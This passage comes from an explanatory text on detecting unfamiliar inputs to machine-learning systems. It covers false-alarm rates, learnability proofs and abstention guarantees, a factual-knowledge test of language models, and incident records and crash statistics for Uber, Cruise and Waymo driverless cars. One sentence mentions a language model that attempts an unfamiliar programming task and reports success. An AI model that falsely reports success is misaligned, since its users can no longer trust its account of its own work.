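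In a test with 200 ImageNet categories, 68 percent of images from one data set very different from the training images produced a set of labels that never occurred in training. Images more similar to the training images matched a set of labels from training more often, because their parts look like parts of familiar objects. Dai and colleagues therefore use the match to decide how to calculate the final score, rather than reject every new set of labels.

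For the obstacle classifier, engineers could list the 400 combinations in the training data and reject the other 800. Those 800 account for 2 percent of the obstacles met in driving, so a car that meets 5,000 obstacles a year would reject 100. At the error rates assumed earlier, this would prevent more than half of all wrong labels, but the network would have labeled 70 of the 100 rejected obstacles correctly.

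The monitor also needs the obstacle's type to look up the combination, and it gets this from the network. If the network misclassifies a deer in fog as a fallen branch, the monitor looks up "fallen branch in fog", which may be on the list. Weather, light and road surface are safer to use because other sensors can measure them independently of the network.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

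Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 percent of these but also rejects 5 percent of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

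Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2 percent. A car that meets 5,000 obstacles a year would raise about 250 false alarms, or nearly five a week. If the fallback is to stop at the side of the road, passengers will soon complain, and the needless stops are themselves a risk. If the car instead asks a person for help, many cars calling at the same time can overload the people who answer.

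The monitor still reduces the share of unfamiliar inputs, from one in 1,000 before the check to one in 19,000 among accepted inputs. Whether this justifies 250 false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. An email filter can set aside a doubtful message with almost no harm, but a car that brakes for a false alarm on a motorway may cause a crash.

For half of its alarms to be right, the monitor would have to reject only about one in 1,000 familiar inputs while still detecting 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

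The detector that did best with ordinary classifiers on Rozumnyi and colleagues' photographs would give much worse results. It catches 35.6 percent of unfamiliar images at the same rate of false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be right. About one in 1,500 accepted inputs would still be unfamiliar.

### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a better algorithm could solve the problem of weak results on near images. It extends the group's 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The algorithm receives only familiar examples. Detection is learnable for a given set of familiar and unfamiliar sources if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, whichever sources from that set it faces.

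In ordinary classification, learning theory can give guarantees that hold for every source of data, because the training and test examples come from the same source. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists for detecting unfamiliar inputs. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a network was trained on deer but not kangaroos, and a brown blur in fog could be either. The right decision depends on how common kangaroos are, and the training data contain no information about that.

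Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues found that, in this case, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but 256^1,000,000 possible images are too many for the result to help in practice. Fang, Li and colleagues also prove more encouraging results, including for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work in every situation.

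*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough for reliable detection. An assumption is needed because any finite set of familiar examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two, just as the six known rows of the table in the first section were compatible with four functions. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one, a monitor that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill up the familiar region.

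Filling the region can take billions of training examples. The monitor needs that many if, for example, each input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, familiar inputs can occur anywhere in that range, and the gap is 0.1. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly enough.

These results fit the benchmarks. A network's features for textures are far from its features for animal photographs, so a gap between the two is plausible. Its features for a kangaroo may be very close to those for a deer, and nobody can measure that gap without pictures of kangaroos.

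### Guarantees for a system that can abstain

A system that can decline to answer can have a guarantee even if new inputs come from a completely different source. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Beyond Perturbations*. Let P be the source of the training data and Q any other source. For a small number ε that the user chooses, their algorithm achieves, with high probability,

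share of P that it rejects + share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong ≤ ε

The algorithm needs labelled training data from P and a batch of unlabelled new inputs from Q. It first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search and rejection until it finds no more such classifiers.

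In the eight-row table, the rules "exactly one 1" and "an odd number of 1s" agree on all six known rows and disagree on 111. If 111 is common among the new inputs, the algorithm rejects it, because the training data don't show which rule is right. If 111 is very rare, the algorithm can accept it, because even a wrong answer would add little to the error.

The new examples are necessary because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy may look ordinary, and the problem is visible only in the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a version of the method on handwriting. They trained it on lower-case letters, and when the new data contained both lower-case letters and capitals, most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

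The formula doesn't limit the share of inputs from Q that the system rejects. That share is at most the share it rejects from P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If 90 percent of new images come from the old source and 10 percent show sandstorms, the system rejects at most 10 percent plus ε. If every image shows a sandstorm, it may reject all of them. The guarantee limits errors, but the engineers still need a fallback that can handle however many inputs the system rejects.

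Other conditions also make the result hard to use in a car. The correct output for each input must stay the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover the town that counts scooter riders as cyclists. The system also needs a batch of new inputs, while a car has to decide about each obstacle immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some users could check batches afterwards. For example, a hospital might notice an unusual group of lung scans and discover a new disease.

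The correct function must also belong to a known class of limited flexibility. If d measures that flexibility and n is the number of examples, ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n), whereas in ordinary learning it shrinks as d/n. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, ε is about 10 percent instead of 1 percent, ignoring constants and logarithms. Large image networks can fit random labels, so their d is far too high for the formula to give a useful limit.

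Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejecting inputs can be unfair. Commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph have made many more mistakes on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A program that rejected those faces would make fewer mistakes but would still serve dark-skinned people worse. The researchers recommend collecting more varied data in such cases, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

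### Requirements for the monitor

A benchmark measures how well a monitor separates one collection of images from another, but a safety argument has to show that the system rarely acts on a wrong output. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* that engineers should therefore derive the monitor's requirements from the safety goal. The usual definition of an unfamiliar input, one that "differs significantly" from the training data, is too vague for this purpose.

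Their safety goal is that the error rate stays below an agreed limit within the operational design domain. They count "uncertain" as a correct output, so only the outputs that the network is certain about have to meet the limit. This leads to two requirements for the monitor:

- Every input it accepts lies inside the operational design domain.
- Every input it accepts is one on which the network is certain.

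Engineers can check the two separately, and the monitor doesn't need to produce accurate probabilities. Many researchers try to improve calibration, so that a network reporting 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues consider this unnecessary for the safety argument, which only has to show that the error rate among accepted inputs is below the limit. By the 3/n rule, showing this for a limit of 0.1 percent requires 3,000 accepted inputs without an error.

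To test the first requirement, engineers need inputs from outside the domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest first selling the camera system as a driver-assistance feature, which owners will use in all reasonable conditions, and recording data for a year. If the later automated version excludes snow, the engineers can check whether the monitor rejects the recorded images of snow.

Some limits on a network's domain cannot be checked from images. If the domain is Munich, for example, a monitor is unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of other German cities. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend describing the domain by visible properties such as weather, although in this case a satellite positioning receiver would show whether the system is in Munich.

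The second requirement needs a definition of "certain" that doesn't rely on the network's own confidence. Cheng and colleagues propose making many small random changes to an input and checking whether the output stays the same. This would reveal inputs close to a boundary between two labels. But a stable output can still be wrong, because a network could label every slightly altered picture of a kangaroo "deer", so the engineers still have to measure the error rate.

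A monitor that rejects every input meets both requirements, so engineers also need to limit how often it rejects familiar inputs. They should base this limit on the drawbacks of using the fallback.

### Language models that guess

Nobody can list all the inputs that are familiar to a language model, because its training text covers so many subjects. The model can also monitor itself. When it can't answer a question reliably, it can output "I don't know", and the user can look up the answer or ask someone else. This is usually a minor inconvenience, so false alarms can be much more frequent in a language model than in a car.

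Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first model guesses wrong on 59 percent, giving 236 wrong answers, and declines the other 164. The second guesses wrong on 4 percent, giving 16 wrong answers, and declines the other 384. About 28 percent of the first model's answers are therefore wrong, compared with less than 3 percent of the second's, which matters to a user who can't check them.

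The rate can be misleading without the number of correct answers, since a model that declined every question would score 0 percent. It also covers only questions of fact. A model that declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar date may still attempt an unfamiliar programming task and report success, so engineers who rely on a model to abstain need to measure how often it does so on the tasks they plan to give it.

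## Driverless cars in situations their designers had not covered

Driverless cars on public roads meet inputs that nobody chose, so their record shows how whole systems, including networks, monitors and fallbacks, cope with situations their designers had not covered. In the United States, companies must report crashes and safety defects, and federal agencies investigate the worst failures. Researchers can also use the crash reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

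### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing. A human operator sat behind the wheel, but the software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table summarises this reconstruction, published in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

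| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
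| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each time it relabelled a woman walking across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. It also never assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled this woman as one.

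The labels probably came from a learned network, and they were wrong throughout. But "bicycle" would have been acceptable if the rest of the software had kept track of where the bicycle was going. The software's designers chose the rules that discarded this information.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, only hard braking or swerving could have helped. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second and rely on the operator in the meantime. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software only slowed the car gently. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

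Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for these encounters. In effect, Uber relied on the operator to handle this whole class of inputs. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the car's radar could interfere with Uber's.

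Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full loop of 11.2 miles, they had covered 560,000 miles, a distance over which average American drivers would cause about 0.006 deaths. A clean record over that distance gave almost no evidence about the risk of deadly crashes, and it also included every time an attentive operator had taken over.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when that can only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

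### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Up to the first collision, the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors after that collision: the software failed to detect where the woman was, registered the wrong part of the taxi as the point of impact, and misjudged the taxi's own position.

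The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 mph to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. One camera showed the woman's lower legs until the taxi stopped. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most collisions, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision, but it is the wrong choice when a person is under the car. Cruise's designers had assumed that the software could tell these situations apart. The failure was partly one of perception, since the images used to train and test a pedestrian detector probably rarely show legs sticking out from under the car that carries the camera. The software that located the taxi on the road and the software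 that chose the fallback also contributed.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said one of the state's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after. Cruise stopped all its driving and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

### School buses

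American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

Waymo's software had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Using this method, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and the old rule made the taxi drive forward.

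The prediction method may well be a learned network, but the failure arose from how its output interacted with an unchanged rule. Tests of the rule with the old predictions were no longer strong evidence that it worked. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that remaining stopped for a school bus took priority. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the failure and no collisions.

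In late November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district, which had asked that the taxis stay off the road while children were travelling (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January the district had counted 23 incidents and said the violations had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The car had detected a doubtful situation and referred it to a person, as a designer would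 want, but the person gave the wrong answer, which no correction to the driving rules would have prevented.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the November 2025 fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

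Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several taxis stopped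 in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten workers answer requests from taxis and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they get five a minute, and no taxi waits. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 taxis are waiting, and the next one will wait ten minutes for an answer.

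The designers had covered dark traffic lights, and each taxi could handle one. They had also assumed that requests for help would arrive roughly independently, an assumption that had worked in smaller power cuts. No test with a single car would have revealed the problem. Stanford CIS notes that some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each vehicle separately.

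Waymo paused the service and told its taxis to park. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the queues, but it also means fewer human checks during a power cut, so the taxis must be able to cross safely without them.

### Floods and roadworks

Two recalls in 2026 concerned conditions that any driver would expect to meet eventually. On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect affected all 3,791 vehicles and every software version since March 2022. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped, because the software detected the hazard but responded too weakly.

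On the same day, as a first remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its taxis away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent solution. In terms of the six grounds, Waymo tried to turn a class of inputs the taxis handled badly into one that cannot occur. The restriction can fail if the forecasts or maps are wrong.

The other recall followed several incidents on freeways. On 11 and 19 April, six taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the taxis identify and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction.

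NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and resumed it on 25 June with new software. The first set of measures had covered only closures that Waymo could know about in advance, and that class of inputs turned out to be too narrow.

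### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These failures come from Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's safety page compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas (Waymo).

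| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in the driver's or Waymo's own vehicle | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance. For crashes that injured a cyclist, Waymo had 9 and human drivers would have had 65. Each of those miles produced camera images that no training set contained, so this is strong evidence that a system can handle an enormous number of unseen inputs acceptably.

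Waymo had few enough serious crashes for chance to affect the comparison. The figures imply about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo's long-run average could plausibly be as high as about 8, which would still be more than 85 percent below the human figure.

Waymo calculates human crash rates by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It counts its own taxis' crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those in which a taxi is hit from behind, which a careful driver can do little to prevent. This probably explains why the reduction is only 48 percent for injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, compared with 96 percent for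 those at intersections.

Police records miss some crashes because people don't report them all. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction varies more with crash severity. In an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

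Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of recent models. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. There is still no comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

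Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo concedes several gaps. It doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also combines data from many software versions, so a dangerous new release could go unnoticed in the total for a while.

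A crash comparison also leaves out most of the failures described above. A taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, and neither does one that blocks a street during a power cut. If the taxis in the freeway construction zones had crashed, those crashes would not have counted either, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

### Classes missing from the record

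A single incident can prove that a class of inputs occurs and that the system handles it badly. One incident on a flooded road proved that Waymo's taxis can encounter deep water at speed. Engineers can also review such incidents to find parameters missing from the written domain, such as the number of other cars requesting help.

We can rarely calculate a failure rate from incidents alone, because we also need the number of encounters. The school district in Austin counted 23 violations by Waymo's taxis. If the taxis met 2,300 stopped school buses in that time, they failed 1 percent of the time, but if they met 23,000, the rate was 0.1 percent. To compare the taxis with human drivers, we would also need to know how often people pass stopped school buses. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that the human rate isn't negligible.

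The record contains no failures from a class of situations that the cars have not yet encountered. If a dangerous situation occurs on average once in a billion miles, there is about a 76 percent chance that it won't occur in 271 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet will encounter it about once every five years, and a fleet five times as large will encounter it about once a year. A company that expands its fleet can therefore expect to discover new classes even if its software doesn't get worse.

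Waymo's record in new cities provides some evidence about how well its driving carries over to unfamiliar places. In Atlanta, Waymo had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 5.4 million miles, according to its June 2026 update (Waymo). It had no crashes with serious injuries, while human drivers would have been expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. The lack of serious injuries is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30 percent chance of the same record.

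Waymo also chose Atlanta, as it chooses all the cities, roads and conditions in which it operates. Uber excluded highways, heavy rain and snow from its tests in Tempe, though not darkness. Such restrictions are a legitimate way to reduce risk, but they also affect the crash rate. Suppose a fleet does 2 percent of its driving in storms, and that driving accounts for 20 percent of its injury crashes. If the company suspends the service during storms, its injury crash rate falls by about 18 percent, although the cars drive no better than before. If the human average still includes storms, the cars also compare more favorably with human drivers.

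None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so the taxis' record and the human rates for those areas cover little driving in snow. A company that wants to start a service in a snowy city needs other evidence, such as supervised test drives there.
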